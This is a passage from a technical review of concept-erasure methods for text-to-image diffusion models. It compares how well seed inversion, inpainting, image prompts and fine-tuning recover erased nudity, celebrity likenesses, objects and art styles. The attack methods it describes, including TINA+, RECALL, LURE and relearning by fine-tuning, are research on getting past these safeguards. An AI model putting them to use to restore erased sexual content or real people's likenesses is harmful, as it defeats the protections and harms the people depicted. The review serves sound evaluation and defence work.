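The text attack's results range from 6% to nearly 100% across the methods, while the results for TINA+ all lie within 17 points of each other. Among the image-trained methods, Scissorhands has the largest gap between the two attacks. On tench, a learned word never recovered the fish and UnlearnDiffAtk recovered it in 6% of cases, but TINA+ recovered it in 80%.

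Training on images brought no visible advantage, since ESD had a lower recovery rate than all three image-trained methods. Each average covers 200 pictures and has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. STEREO's lead of 10 to 13.5 points over the image-trained methods is less likely to be chance, but it may come partly from the general damage that STEREO does to a model.

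The table lacks the original model, which a proper comparison would include, but AdvUnlearn may be a fair substitute. In its standard form, it retrains the text encoder and leaves the denoiser unchanged, so with an empty prompt the model should behave almost like the original. This fits the results of Rusanovsky and colleagues, in which AdvUnlearn was within 0.04 of the original model on their relative-distance measure for all four objects. If AdvUnlearn's 85.0% is roughly what an unchanged denoiser scores, then EraseDiff at 84.5%, SalUn at 82.5% and Scissorhands at 86.0% are practically indistinguishable from the original model.

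*TEA (2026)*, which introduces another method that edits only the text encoder, reports an average recovery rate below 5% under text attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4. A model can therefore withstand text attacks almost completely even when its denoiser, including the image prior, is unchanged.

### Nudity, styles and celebrities

SalUn did better on nudity. TINA+ recovered it in 73.7% of pictures, the lowest rate among eight methods.

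| Method | UnlearnDiffAtk | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 13.4% | 73.7% |
| ESD | 76.1% | 86.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.2% | 92.4% |
| RECE | 63.4% | 93.2% |
| MACE | 81.7% | 93.2% |
| UCE | 78.9% | 97.5% |
| STEREO | 25.4% | 97.5% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 97.9% | 100% |

The earlier version, TINA, also reported its lowest figure for SalUn, at 71.1%. Rusanovsky and colleagues got a similar result with a different inversion method, which recovered nudity less often from SalUn's model than from any other they tried. Since several methods agree, SalUn's training probably did change how the denoiser handles nude images when it has no prompt.

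It is less clear whether the change is specific to nudity. SalUn's nudity models have a high FID in both *TEA* and the experiments by Chen and colleagues, which indicates that they produce poor images in general. A model that has become worse at drawing people would also reproduce naked people less accurately. Inverting pictures of clothed people with the same model would help to separate the two explanations. Even if erasure caused the whole difference from AdvUnlearn's 92.4%, SalUn's model still reproduced nudity in almost three-quarters of the pictures.

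STEREO had the opposite pattern. It resisted inversion best for objects but hardly at all for nudity, where the rate rose from 81.0% with TINA to 97.5% with TINA+. TINA's percentages fit a total of 142 pictures and TINA+'s fit a total of 118, so the two may have used different sets, which could account for some of the rise.

For Van Gogh's style, TINA+ recovered 46% from STEREO's model, 60% from ESD's and between 68% and 74% from the other six. None of the eight methods was image-trained. In the STEREO failures that Xiang and colleagues examined, the composition had survived but the brushwork and strong colours had not. They suggest that a style is spread more thinly through the weights than an object, so adversarial training disturbs it more easily. A seed latent may also hold composition more easily than fine texture, in which case some of the loss would come from the test rather than the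 erasure.

The contrast between text attacks and inverted latents was sharpest for celebrities. After STEREO erased Taylor Swift, Elon Musk and Adam Lambert, all five text attacks failed completely on all three, while TINA+ brought them back in 94%, 46% and 64% of pictures respectively. The random network used as a control "recovered" Taylor Swift in 88% of pictures with TINA but in none with TINA+, so the control directly supports the 94% result for her.

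### What the activity inside the network adds

Xiang and colleagues tested whether inverted seeds engage anything connected with the erased concept in ESD models, since the denoiser could in principle reproduce a picture without doing so. They fed the denoiser 50 inverted seeds for each of the four objects, using the null prompt, and plotted the seeds and the resulting middle-layer activity in two dimensions. The seeds didn't separate by object, but the activity formed four distinct clusters. Xiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the seeds activate what remains of the concepts.

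The design weakens this conclusion. Each object had its own ESD model, so part of the separation between the four clusters could come from differences in the networks' weights rather than the objects. Clusters would also be likely if all the seeds had gone through one network, because even a model with no special knowledge of churches would respond differently to a pointed grey building and a fish. The absence of clusters among the seeds also doesn't prove that they are pure noise, since Staniszewski and colleagues found that inverted latents contain traces of the picture, which such a plot could easily miss.

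The results carry over to a different kind of denoiser. PixArt uses a transformer where Stable Diffusion mostly uses convolutions. After Xiang and colleagues used ESD to erase parachutes from PixArt, the prompt produced none in 50 attempts, while TINA+ recovered them in 42 of 50. That 84% recovery rate is the same as for the Stable Diffusion model from which ESD had erased parachutes.

### Searching for a seed with the prompt still in place

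In November 2026, Li and colleagues described a test that uses prompts again, called IVO (Initial latent Variable Optimization). It starts from the inverted latent of a picture that shows the concept, then adjusts this latent while the prompt still names the concept. The adjustment aims to make the erased model's predictions match the original model's for the same prompt, and to keep the picture consistent with that prompt. Across eight erasure methods, IVO brought concepts back more effectively than the earlier attacks that Li and colleagues tried.

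IVO is a good test of whether an edited model is safe against someone who controls the seed, but a weaker test of the image prior, because the original model guides the search and the erased model still receives the concept's name. Li and colleagues also point out that a high recovery rate can come from fooling the detector, so they use CLIP to check whether each picture fits its prompt. Fooling the detector is a greater risk for a search that can move the seed freely than for TINA+, which has a specific picture to reproduce.

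Li and colleagues also propose an erasure method, CeFlune, which shows why the difference matters. CeFlune compares how parts of the denoiser respond to the concept's name and to the null prompt, then trains the parts that respond most to the name to respond as the original model does to the null prompt. In their tests, IVO recovered fewer concepts from CeFlune's models than from those of other erasure methods. But because the target is the original model's null response, this part of the training doesn't push the model to remove the concept from its image prior. An inversion test with an empty prompt could well recover the concept.

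### Controls that would settle more

A random network is a weak control because it can't draw anything. A better control would be a model trained normally on everything except the concept. A model trained without churches could still draw stone, windows and sky, and it might combine them into a church when an inverted latent supplied the layout. EraseDiff's 94% recovery rate for churches would be strong evidence that the concept was still there if TINA+ recovered churches from this control 20% of the time, but weak evidence if it recovered them 80% of the time.

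Xiang and colleagues came close to running a control of this kind by accident. They had planned to test PixArt with tench, but found that the unedited model couldn't generate one and switched to parachutes. Inverting pictures of tench with that model would have shown how well a competent denoiser reproduces a fish it can't generate from a prompt. The control would have been imperfect, because PixArt's training images may have included tench under other names.

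Small models would allow a cleaner test. The SalUn and EraseDiff papers both use CIFAR-10 models retrained without the erased classes as a standard for their own methods. Someone could invert pictures of airplanes with a model trained without airplanes, repeat the test on models that had airplanes erased by SalUn and EraseDiff, and compare the three recovery rates. The results might not carry over fully to Stable Diffusion, but they would show whether inversion can distinguish a model that had a concept erased from one that never learned it.

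The inversion studies also leave out gradient ascent and task vectors, which showed the strongest evidence of removing a concept in the tests by Lu and colleagues. If any existing method lowers the recovery rate from inverted latents, it should be one of these. A low rate would count as removal only if the same model could still reproduce pictures of other things. The tests with TINA and TINA+ also omit Selective Amnesia.

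The most informative experiment for SalUn, EraseDiff and Scissorhands would be to give these three image-trained models the original model's seeds, which would need no new tools. This would show whether their null predictions have moved further from the original than ESD's, or have stayed as close to it as UCE's. TINA+ uses the erased model for both inversion and generation, which can hide such a change, as it apparently did for ESD in the white-box tests of M-ErasureBench.

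## Recovery from half-finished images, masked images and image prompts

Some tests give the erased model a half-finished or partly masked picture of the concept to complete, or a full picture to use as the starting point for a new one. If the concept appears in the output, the model may still be able to generate it, or the input may already have contained it. The tests differ mainly in how well they separate these two explanations.

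### Finishing what the original model started

Lu and colleagues let the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 run the first 5 or 10 of 50 sampling steps for a concept. They then gave the noisy latent to a model with that concept erased, which ran the remaining steps. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the concept in the final images. For the unedited model, the rate was 78.0%.

| Method | Original ran 5 steps | Original ran 10 steps |
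|---|---|---|
| UCE | 42.7% | 62.1% |
| ESD-x | 37.8% | 54.8% |
| RECE | 36.5% | 45.4% |
| ESD-u | 32.5% | 36.9% |
| STEREO | 3.2% | 21.2% |
| Task vector | 2.4% | 6.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.1% | 3.2% |

This is the clearest evidence that training on images can remove a concept. Models erased with gradient ascent or task vectors, the two image-trained methods, almost never finished the picture correctly. STEREO had matched task vectors under textual inversion, but when the original model had run the first 10 steps, STEREO brought the concept back more than three times as often. STEREO's pictures also matched the concept's name slightly better than ESD-u's did (CLIP scores of 27.8 and 27.5), so some may have come close to the concept without the classifier recognizing it.

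The erased model has to generate most of the detail itself. On Stable Diffusion's standard noise schedule, the clean latent has a weight of about 0.12 after 5 steps and 0.19 after 10, while the noise has a weight of about 0.98 or more. An untrained network can pass an inversion test, but it would fail here because it couldn't remove the noise.

However, the faint image does reveal the layout. *Concept Corrector* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) had Stable Diffusion 2.1 predict the finished picture partway through generation, and used a vision-language model to check the prediction for nudity. A single check after 10 of 50 steps, with the rest of the run redirected if necessary, reduced the share of pictures with nudity from 61.5% to between 12% and 14%, so the check must have spotted most of the nude figures by step 10.

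After 10 steps, the latent can contain enough information for a competent denoiser to predict roughly what the picture will show. UCE's 62.1% means that its model could often use this information to produce a recognisable object, but a model that had never seen the object might sometimes do the same. The low scores are more informative, because the gradient ascent and task vector models were given the same information and still failed.

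General damage probably doesn't explain this failure, because the models edited by gradient ascent still produced recognisable pictures of unrelated concepts 52.2% of the time, compared with 3.2% for the erased ones. The choice of layers mattered, as it did under textual inversion. ESD-u scored 36.9% and ESD-x scored 54.8%.

A bigger uncertainty is which prompt the erased model received for its share of the steps, which Lu and colleagues don't specify. If the prompt named the concept, the low scores could partly reflect a changed response to the name. Repeating the test with the null prompt would show how much of the effect comes from the image prior.

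### Filling in a hole

In the same study, Lu and colleagues also tested inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of a picture. They took 512-by-512-pixel pictures of each concept and masked a central square 225 pixels wide. They ran the classifier on the completed picture and used CLIP to compare the filled square with the concept's name.

| Method | Concept recognised in whole picture | CLIP score inside the square |
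|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 77.7% | 29.5 |
| UCE | 69.1% | 26.9 |
| ESD-x | 69.1% | 26.8 |
| ESD-u | 68.5% | 23.9 |
| RECE | 68.2% | 26.3 |
| Task vector | 66.8% | 25.9 |
| STEREO | 63.8% | 22.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 61.7% | 24.8 |

The gap between UCE and gradient ascent shrinks from 59 points to 7. But the masked square covers only 19% of the picture, and the classifier also received the rest, which may still show a church's steeple.

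How much this inflates the scores depends on how often the classifier can recognise the object from its surroundings alone. If it could do so in 60% of pictures with the square left blank, filling the square would add 17.7 points for the unedited model, 9.1 for UCE and only 1.7 for gradient ascent. If it could do so in only 30%, filling the square would add 47.7 points for the unedited model and 31.7 for gradient ascent, so the model erased by gradient ascent would have kept two-thirds of its ability. Running the classifier on the masked pictures would give the actual rate, but Lu and colleagues don't report doing so.

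The CLIP scores avoid the problem because they cover only the square, but they don't show an advantage for training on images. STEREO and ESD-u had the lowest scores, and task vectors did only slightly better than RECE. The inpainting results therefore don't confirm the large advantage that gradient ascent and task vectors had in the completion test.

### Inpainting nudity

In *ACE*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured what the input contained. They generated 200 full-length pictures of men and women, then inpainted the clothed areas using 20 prompts. Some prompts asked for nudity directly, while others mentioned things like bikinis.

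The original pictures had 30 detections of nudity per 100 images. After inpainting, the count was 81 for the unedited model, 56 for SPM, 40 for ACE and 38 for AdvUnlearn. Many of AdvUnlearn's 38 detections may have been in the original pictures, so that figure alone could overstate its failure. Subtracting 30 from 38 wouldn't show how many detections the model added, because inpainting replaces part of each picture.

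AdvUnlearn's standard form leaves the denoiser and its image prior unchanged, so its low count also shows how much this test depends on text.

Meng and colleagues compared ten methods on Stable Diffusion 2.1 using the image attack from MMA-Diffusion, which also tries to produce nudity through inpainting. Their comparison includes only one of the four main image-trained methods, SalUn, which they trained on nudity as Fan and colleagues had done. The table shows seven of the ten methods.

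| Method | Nudity from ordinary prompts | Nudity from the image attack |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 45.0% | 69.7% |
| Receler | 19.0% | 40.9% |
| RECE | 2.0% | 38.1% |
| MACE | 5.0% | 37.7% |
| SLD, strongest setting | 3.5% | 27.5% |
| SalUn | 5.5% | 26.4% |
| Concept Corrector | 4.0% | 19.3% |

SalUn had the lowest recovery rate, 26.4%, of the methods that change the denoiser's weights. SLD did almost as well with the original weights, and Concept Corrector, which also keeps them, had the lowest rate of all. SalUn's result is therefore weak evidence that it removed nudity from the image prior. Meng and colleagues don't give a rate for the unedited model, so it's also unclear how much nudity the attack would produce without any erasure.

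Concept Corrector checks the predicted picture after 10 and 30 of 50 steps. If it finds the concept, it changes the cross-attention for the remaining steps. After the early check, it steers the parts of the picture that match the concept towards a substitute description, such as a fully clothed person. After the later check, it steers the whole picture, because fewer steps remain to correct it. On ordinary prompts, it kept targeted objects and artistic styles to under 5% of images, but shocking content still appeared in 37%. Anyone who can edit the sampling code can remove the checks.

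SalUn erased other concepts less reliably when tested with ordinary prompts. Birds still appeared in 36.0% of its images and Van Gogh's style in 88.0%, compared with 89.5% and 99.5% for the unedited model.

### Editing a picture without naming what is in it

Wang and colleagues developed ACE because a user can edit a picture of an erased character without naming it. For example, someone can upload a picture of Pikachu and ask the model to add sunglasses. If an erasure method has changed only the model's prediction for "Pikachu", this request doesn't trigger the erasure.

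They tested this with ten cartoon characters and the editor LEDITS++, which inverts a picture through the erased model and then changes part of it. For each character, they made 15 pictures with Stable Diffusion 3 and gave each one 11 edits, such as adding a hat. They used CLIP to measure how well the results still matched the character's name. They repeated the test with another editor, MasaCtrl, this time using prompts that named the character.

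| Method | Generated from a prompt with the name | Edited with LEDITS++ | Edited with MasaCtrl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.301 | 0.308 | 0.312 |
| ESD | 0.227 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| RECE | 0.176 | 0.300 | 0.238 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.166 | 0.310 | 0.245 |
| ACE | 0.175 | 0.274 | 0.196 |

The characters survived editing with LEDITS++ almost unchanged in every model except ACE's. This doesn't prove that the other models could draw them. AdvUnlearn's edited pictures differed from the originals by only 0.011 on LPIPS, a measure of visible difference, compared with 0.063 for the unedited model, so the editor had mostly returned the picture it received. With MasaCtrl, the scores fell further, probably because the prompts contained the name.

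ACE defines the concept by its prompt, but unlike the main image-trained methods, it has a term for the null prediction. Besides ESD's loss, it trains the model towards

$$\epsilon_{\text{null}}\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon^*_{\text{null}}+\eta\,(\epsilon^*_c-\epsilon^*_{\text{null}})$$

The plus sign may look like a mistake, since it makes the null prediction *more* like the concept. But guidance pushes the sampler away from the null prediction. If training reaches this target and leaves the prediction for some other prompt $p$ unchanged, the guided prediction becomes

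$$\epsilon^*_{\text{null}}+w\,(\epsilon^*_p-\epsilon^*_{\text{null}})-\eta\,(w-1)\,(\epsilon^*_c-\epsilon^*_{\text{null}})$$

The last term steers away from the concept whatever the prompt is. Its coefficient is 19.5 when $\eta=3$, the value that Wang and colleagues use, and the guidance scale $w$ is 7.5. The term disappears when $w=1$.

With an empty prompt, the sampler uses the null prediction itself, which training has moved towards the concept. Wang and colleagues recognise this risk and reduce it by also subtracting the direction of a randomly chosen related concept. Even so, ACE's model might well bring the concept back in an inversion test with an empty prompt. A model can resist editing because its image prior has changed, even if the prior still contains the concept.

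### Starting from another picture

Image-to-image generation adds noise to an existing picture and denoises the result, usually with a text prompt. More noise leaves less of the picture. Halfway through Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, the clean latent still has a weight of about 0.53, so finding the concept in the output is weak evidence that the model retains it.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back*, tested ten erasure methods in this way, mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.4: ESD, UCE, RECE, Receler, AdvUnlearn, SPM, MACE, Forget-Me-Not, DoCo and ConceptPrune. They did not test Selective Amnesia, SalUn, EraseDiff or Scissorhands. They call the input picture an image prompt, but it supplies the noisy starting latent.

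For each concept, the researchers used one reference picture from another source. They also developed RECALL, a white-box test that uses the erased model to adjust the input picture and combines it with the original text prompt. The table gives recovery rates averaged over the ten methods. The nudity results are for I2P prompts.

| Input | Nudity | Van Gogh's style | Church | Parachute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
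| Text only | 24.3% | 59.6% | 26.4% | 19.0% |
| Reference picture only | 9.0% | 0.0% | 15.2% | 83.2% |
| Text and a picture of noise | 10.5% | 26.2% | 13.6% | 15.4% |
| Text and the reference picture | 27.7% | 37.2% | 34.6% | 69.2% |
| Text and the adjusted picture (RECALL) | 80.8% | 97.4% | 73.4% | 97.0% |

The reference picture alone often brought back a parachute, perhaps because a parachute's simple shape survives the noise. For parachutes, then, the input may explain most of the recovery. The picture alone seldom brought back the other concepts and never brought back Van Gogh's style.

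Compared with a picture of noise, the reference picture raised recovery for every concept, by 11 points for Van Gogh's style, 17 for nudity, 21 for churches and 54 for parachutes. For Van Gogh's style, adding the reference picture to the text still lowered the rate from 59.6% to 37.2%. Starting from a picture of noise lowered it further, to 26.2%, so the way the input enters the model has its own effect.

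RECALL's much higher rates are harder to interpret. The adjusted picture starts with some of the reference image in it, and the procedure mixes in more. The search also makes many attempts, stopping as soon as the concept appears, while the plain picture is tried only once. And because RECALL keeps a text prompt for the concept, the test doesn't isolate the image prior.

Liu and colleagues argue that the models aren't simply copying the reference. They repeated the test on ESD and UCE with three other pictures for nudity and churches. ESD's recovery rate ranged from 71.8% to 86.6% for nudity and from 92% to 96% for churches. UCE's ranged from 75.4% to 78.2% for nudity and from 66% to 72% for churches. The outputs were more varied than those from the reference picture alone.

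This makes plain copying unlikely, but the input could still be helping. The prompts differ between outputs, so the backgrounds would vary even if every church followed the same outline. Running RECALL on a model that had never seen the concept would be a useful control.

### Pictures that enter as prompts

An adapter such as IP-Adapter turns a picture into vectors and feeds them to the denoiser through extra cross-attention layers, much as Bi-Erasing does. Generation starts from ordinary random noise, so the starting latent contains no church and the denoiser has to generate one from the image features.

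UCE should give little protection against image prompts, because the adapter processes the picture with its own matrices, which UCE doesn't edit. Bi-Erasing trains the model's response to image vectors, but its reported tests use text prompts. Weng and colleagues' benchmark includes text prompts, learned embeddings and inverted latents, but no image prompts.

There appears to be no published direct comparison of Selective Amnesia, SalUn, EraseDiff and Scissorhands on image prompts. A test with an image-prompt adapter would avoid supplying the layout, but it would need its own control, because the adapter has learned from a large set of pictures and might supply knowledge of the concept that the erased denoiser lacks.

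## Damage to other concepts and the return of erased ones under further training

In tests by Lu and colleagues, the models that best resisted recovery of the erased concept were also among the worst at drawing other concepts. On concepts that nobody had tried to erase, a classifier recognised 75.0% of the pictures made with UCE, 71.3% with ESD-x, 60.4% with task vectors, 52.8% with STEREO and 52.2% with gradient ascent. The unedited model scored about 78% elsewhere in the same study. If that is a fair baseline, gradient ascent lowered the score on unrelated concepts by a third, and UCE lowered it by about 4%.

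More resistance doesn't always mean more damage to other concepts, though. ESD-u scored 70.4%, less than a point below ESD-x, although textual inversion recovered erased concepts from it only half as often. STEREO did nearly as much harm as gradient ascent but was more than six times as likely to finish pictures that the original model had begun, so damage to other concepts doesn't prove that the erased one is gone.

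### Why erasing one concept disturbs others

Write $g_f$ for the gradient of the error on pictures of the erased concept, $g_r$ for the gradient of the error on some other concept, and $\eta$ for the learning rate. One step of gradient ascent changes the other concept's error by about

$$\Delta\ell_r\approx\eta\,\langle g_r,g_f\rangle$$

Images of churches and castles both show stone walls, windows and sky, and the denoiser probably draws these with many of the same weights. Suppose a network has one weight for stone and one for steeples, with error gradients $g_f=(1,1)$ for churches and $g_r=(1,0)$ for castles. A step along $g_f$ that raises the error on churches by 0.2 also raises the error on castles by 0.1. An edit to the text pathway can avoid much of this damage, because it can change the response to the word "church" without changing how the model draws stone.

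Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LURE* that such overlap is normal, though not guaranteed, because all concepts share the same convolutions and attention weights.

The gradient-ascent loss has no retain term to protect other concepts, such as castles. SalUn, EraseDiff and Scissorhands all have one, so they may do less damage. It isn't always clear what counts as damage. For example, Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also remove Edvard Munch's.

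### Damage from the image-trained methods

UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark from 2024, combines artistic styles with objects, so testers can check whether erasing one style harms the objects or the other styles. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) uses it with 50 styles and 20 objects to test a method that needs no separate step to repair damage. The method trains the model so that its images contain as little information as possible about the erased prompt. Ideally, the edited model would respond to the concept's name as the original responds to no prompt:

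$$p_\theta(x\mid c)=p_{\theta^*}(x)$$

This should do little harm, but only because the target is the original image prior, with the concept still in it.

Image-trained methods can do considerable harm when they erase nudity. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues, 2025) measured image quality on 10,000 everyday captions, using public weights that other researchers had prepared to evaluate AdvUnlearn.

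| Model with nudity erased | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing erased | 17 | 31.1 |
| UCE | 17 | 30.9 |
| ESD | 18 | 30.2 |
| SalUn | 34 | 28.7 |
| Scissorhands | 129 | 23.7 |
| EraseDiff | 233 | 18.0 |

EraseDiff's model drew a clothed person regardless of the prompt. Wu and Harandi had reported an FID of only 19.45 for Scissorhands on similar captions, so the damage evidently depends on how the model is trained as well as on the method. The ranking by damage matches the inversion results of Rusanovsky and colleagues, in which EraseDiff's and Scissorhands' nudity-erased models had changed far more than SalUn's, even for ordinary photographs.

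The *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* reports results for Selective Amnesia on unsafe content. The method reduced the share of images showing the target from 64.7% to 33.0%, but it also lowered pinpoint-ness, a score that rewards precise erasure, from 0.589 to 0.102. ESD had similar results, at 34.4% and 0.127. UCE kept a pinpoint-ness of 0.550 but left the target in 60.4% of images.

### Things that usually appear with the concept

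Averages such as FID can miss damage to concepts that usually appear with the erased one. *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied three such concepts: people for nudity, stars for Van Gogh and fresh water for tench. After erasure, the model is prompted for the associated concept, and CLIP labels each picture as either that concept or one of 80 unrelated objects. The CARE score is the share of pictures that CLIP labels as the associated concept. Its correlation with human judgements was 0.905.

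The next table gives the results for tench, the only concept on which they tested SalUn and EraseDiff. The last column shows how often a word learned by textual inversion made the model generate the fish again.

| Model with tench erased | CARE score for fresh water | FID | Tench from a learned word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing erased | 0.95 | 14.1 | 98.0% |
| SalUn | 0.96 | 14.1 | 91.6% |
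| EraseDiff | 0.93 | 12.6 | 87.0% |
| ESD | 0.83 | 13.2 | 94.8% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.66 | 14.3 | 95.2% |
| STEREO | 0.62 | 15.9 | 3.6% |
| ReCARE | 0.97 | 14.3 | 0.4% |

SalUn and EraseDiff did almost no visible harm, and prompting the erased models with the name "tench" produced almost no images of the fish. However, a learned word recovered the fish nearly as often as in the original model, as would be expected if training had mainly cut the link from the name to the fish.

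ReCARE, Kim and colleagues' own method, collects words that fit pictures of the concept, discards those too close to it or too far from it, and trains the model to keep its response to the rest. To erase the concept, it trains against both the concept's name and learned words that bring the concept back. The results show that a model can resist textual inversion without losing the companion. But because ReCARE trains against learned words, its 0.4% may mean only that textual inversion no longer recovers the fish, not that the model has lost it.

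The damage was greater for nudity. The score for "person" fell from 0.97 to 0.36 with AdvUnlearn and 0.11 with STEREO, although some of STEREO's pictures contained people too degraded for CLIP to recognise. When Kim and colleagues replaced CLIP with SigLIP, a similar network, AdvUnlearn rose from second-worst to best, at 0.80 compared with 0.47 for the original. This contradicts their conclusion that the ranking stayed consistent. The CARE score therefore depends partly on the network used to score the pictures.

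### Teaching the concept again

Further training is another way to check whether a model retains an erased concept. If the model recovers the concept after a little training, it may never have lost it.

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested whether further training brings back erased concepts. They tested ESD and UCE, neither of which erases concepts by training on images of them. They fine-tuned the erased models on ten object classes using DreamBooth, which teaches a model a new subject from a few pictures. Recognition rose from 0.5% to 47.0% for ESD and from 11.2% to 58.3% for UCE, compared with 74.9% for the original model.

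Reversing ESD's training signal raised recognition to 76.7% for ESD and 48.8% for UCE. These figures are harder to interpret because the published formula doesn't make clear whether the erased or the original model supplies the training target. If the erased model supplies it, and ESD has reached its own target, the prediction for "church" already points away from churches, so strengthening that signal would erase them further. The nearly complete recovery is easier to explain if the original model supplied the target, in which case the procedure copied the concept back from that model.

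LURE, a method by Sun and colleagues, recovers several erased concepts at once from three images of each. They tested it on UCE, RECE and SPEED, which edits weights in directions chosen to preserve other concepts. None of these erasure methods trains on images. After UCE had erased four objects, LURE raised recognition of English springers from 0% to 92.0%, of parachutes from 0% to 95.8%, and of French horns and golf balls from nearly 0% to 100%.

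Some of this success comes from LURE's separate verifier, which is trained on real pictures and accepts an output only if it looks like the target. In another test with three erased objects, LURE averaged 85.8% with the verifier and 68.0% without it. Plain fine-tuning on all three objects together averaged 30.7%. Sun and colleagues blame conflicting gradients for this, and LURE adds a penalty that pushes the model's predictions for different concepts apart.

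*Memory Self-Regeneration* includes three of the four image-trained methods, leaving out Selective Amnesia. Polowczyk and colleagues start with a few pictures of the concept, invert them through the erased model and blend the resulting latents to make more training pictures. They then train a small set of added weights and leave the original ones fixed. Their recovery score is the share of the lost ability that comes back:

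$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{after training}-\text{erased}}{\text{original}-\text{erased}}$$

| Method | Nudity | Parachute | Church | Garbage truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 60.2% | 80.9% | 72.1% | 49.0% |
| SalUn | 7.9% | 84.8% | 62.2% | 51.0% |
| EraseDiff | 7.0% | 52.1% | 51.1% | 17.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 18.4% | 4.1% | 18.0% | 8.0% |
| Scissorhands | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Objects erased with SalUn came back about as easily as those erased with ESD, while those erased with EraseDiff came back less easily. Concepts erased with Scissorhands hardly came back. Polowczyk and colleagues distinguish short-term forgetting, in which the model still has the knowledge but prompts no longer retrieve it, from long-term forgetting, in which something else has replaced the knowledge. They place SalUn, EraseDiff, Scissorhands and AdvUnlearn in the long-term group for nudity.

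AdvUnlearn doesn't fit that explanation, because its denoiser is unchanged and retains its full ability to draw parachutes. Its scores must be low because the word is hard to reconnect to the image, and the same could be true of other methods. Scissorhands' nudity model may instead have been too damaged to draw much of anything, since its FID was still 118 after the extra training. The same training improved the FID of EraseDiff's nudity model from 233 to 59, and UnlearnDiffAtk then recovered nudity from it in 47% of cases, up from 2%.

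### Remembering or learning afresh

A model may relearn an erased concept quickly only because it is good at learning. A network that can draw fins, scales and water could learn to draw a tench from a few photographs even if it had never been trained on one. DreamBooth is a method for teaching a diffusion model a new subject from a few images.

Some results do look like new learning. After LURE, models drew golf balls more reliably than the original model did. When Polowczyk and colleagues used a single pair of pictures on the model erased with ESD, nudity returned for 83% of prompts, compared with 68% for three pairs. The single pair also gave a worse FID (32 versus 23), which suggests the model was partly copying its examples.

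Polowczyk and colleagues ran a partial control on ESD and UCE. They trained the added weights on pictures of nude men only, then generated 100 pictures of women. In ESD's model, detections of female breasts rose from 39 to 158, the same as the original model's count, and detections of female genitalia rose from 5 to 49. The training pictures showed neither, so the model must have kept much of this knowledge. The experiment did not include any method that erases a concept by training on images.

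The inversion tests lack a control model trained without the concept. Such a model would help here too, if it received the same fine-tuning as the erased model. If the erased model needed 50 steps to draw airplanes and the control needed 500, that would be good evidence of retained knowledge. If both needed 50, fast relearning would not be evidence that any knowledge had survived erasure. The retrained CIFAR-10 models could again serve as the control for SalUn and EraseDiff.

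A test of relearning speed also needs a control, because a damaged model may learn everything slowly. One could teach both models a second object that neither has seen. If the erased model learns that object at a normal speed but relearns airplanes slowly, general damage can't explain the slow relearning.

### Training on other images

Further training can help undo an erasure even when the new pictures leave out the erased concept. If the erased concept is churches, a training step that makes the model better at castles also lowers its error on churches by about $\eta\langle g_f,g_r\rangle$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the error on churches and castles. This overlap between gradients is also what spreads the damage to castles during erasure.

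In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) took models that had a concept erased and fine-tuned them on ten related concepts in turn, starting with the most similar. When the erased concept was golf balls, the first was golf clubs and the last was piano keyboards. They generated 50 training images of each concept with Stable Diffusion 3 and used a classifier to discard any that showed the erased concept. The study covers SalUn, EraseDiff and Selective Amnesia, but not Scissorhands.

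After further training, golf balls appeared in 46% of test pictures for SalUn and 54% for ESD-u, up from 0% for both. UCE reached only 11% and Receler 4%. Van Gogh's style rose from 15% to 70% for SalUn and from 13% to 60% for EraseDiff, but this is weaker evidence because the training pictures included Neo-Impressionism and other styles close to his. For Selective Amnesia, recognition of Brad Pitt rose from 6% to 33%, about half the original model's 68%. George, Dasaraju and colleagues don't count this as a revival because the pictures didn't match their prompts closely enough.

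Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities. They also erased automobiles, ships and birds, then fine-tuned on pictures of other objects. The table shows how often the erased targets appeared when the prompt named them.

| Method | Celebrities: before | Celebrities: after | Objects: before | Objects: after |
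|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 91.3% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| Scissorhands | 7.5% | 89.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

The celebrity results are the best evidence in these studies that image-trained erasure leaves the concept in the model. A model can't produce Andrew Garfield's likeness just from general skill at drawing faces or from training on pictures of other actors. After fine-tuning, EraseDiff's model went from drawing none of the erased celebrities to drawing them in over two-thirds of pictures, so most of that knowledge must have survived in its weights. SalUn's object result is less informative because the erasure had mostly failed before fine-tuning began.

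Celebrities erased with Scissorhands came back almost completely under further training, whereas objects erased with it barely returned under the training used by Polowczyk and colleagues. The two studies used different erased models, targets and training, so the zeros in the earlier table don't establish that Scissorhands erases concepts permanently.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also prove a result about a much simpler denoiser, a matrix $W$ that predicts the noise as $Wx_t$. Suppose that erasure has set $W$ to zero in some subspace $C$, and let $P_C$ be the projection onto it. The gradient of the ordinary training loss in that subspace is then

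$$P_C\nabla_W L=-2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;P_C$$

It isn't zero, so further training can change the erased weights. They conclude that the concept must partly return whenever the new training overlaps with $C$. But changing the weights doesn't necessarily bring it back. If the new images contain nothing in $C$, the best matrix removes anything in $C$ as noise.

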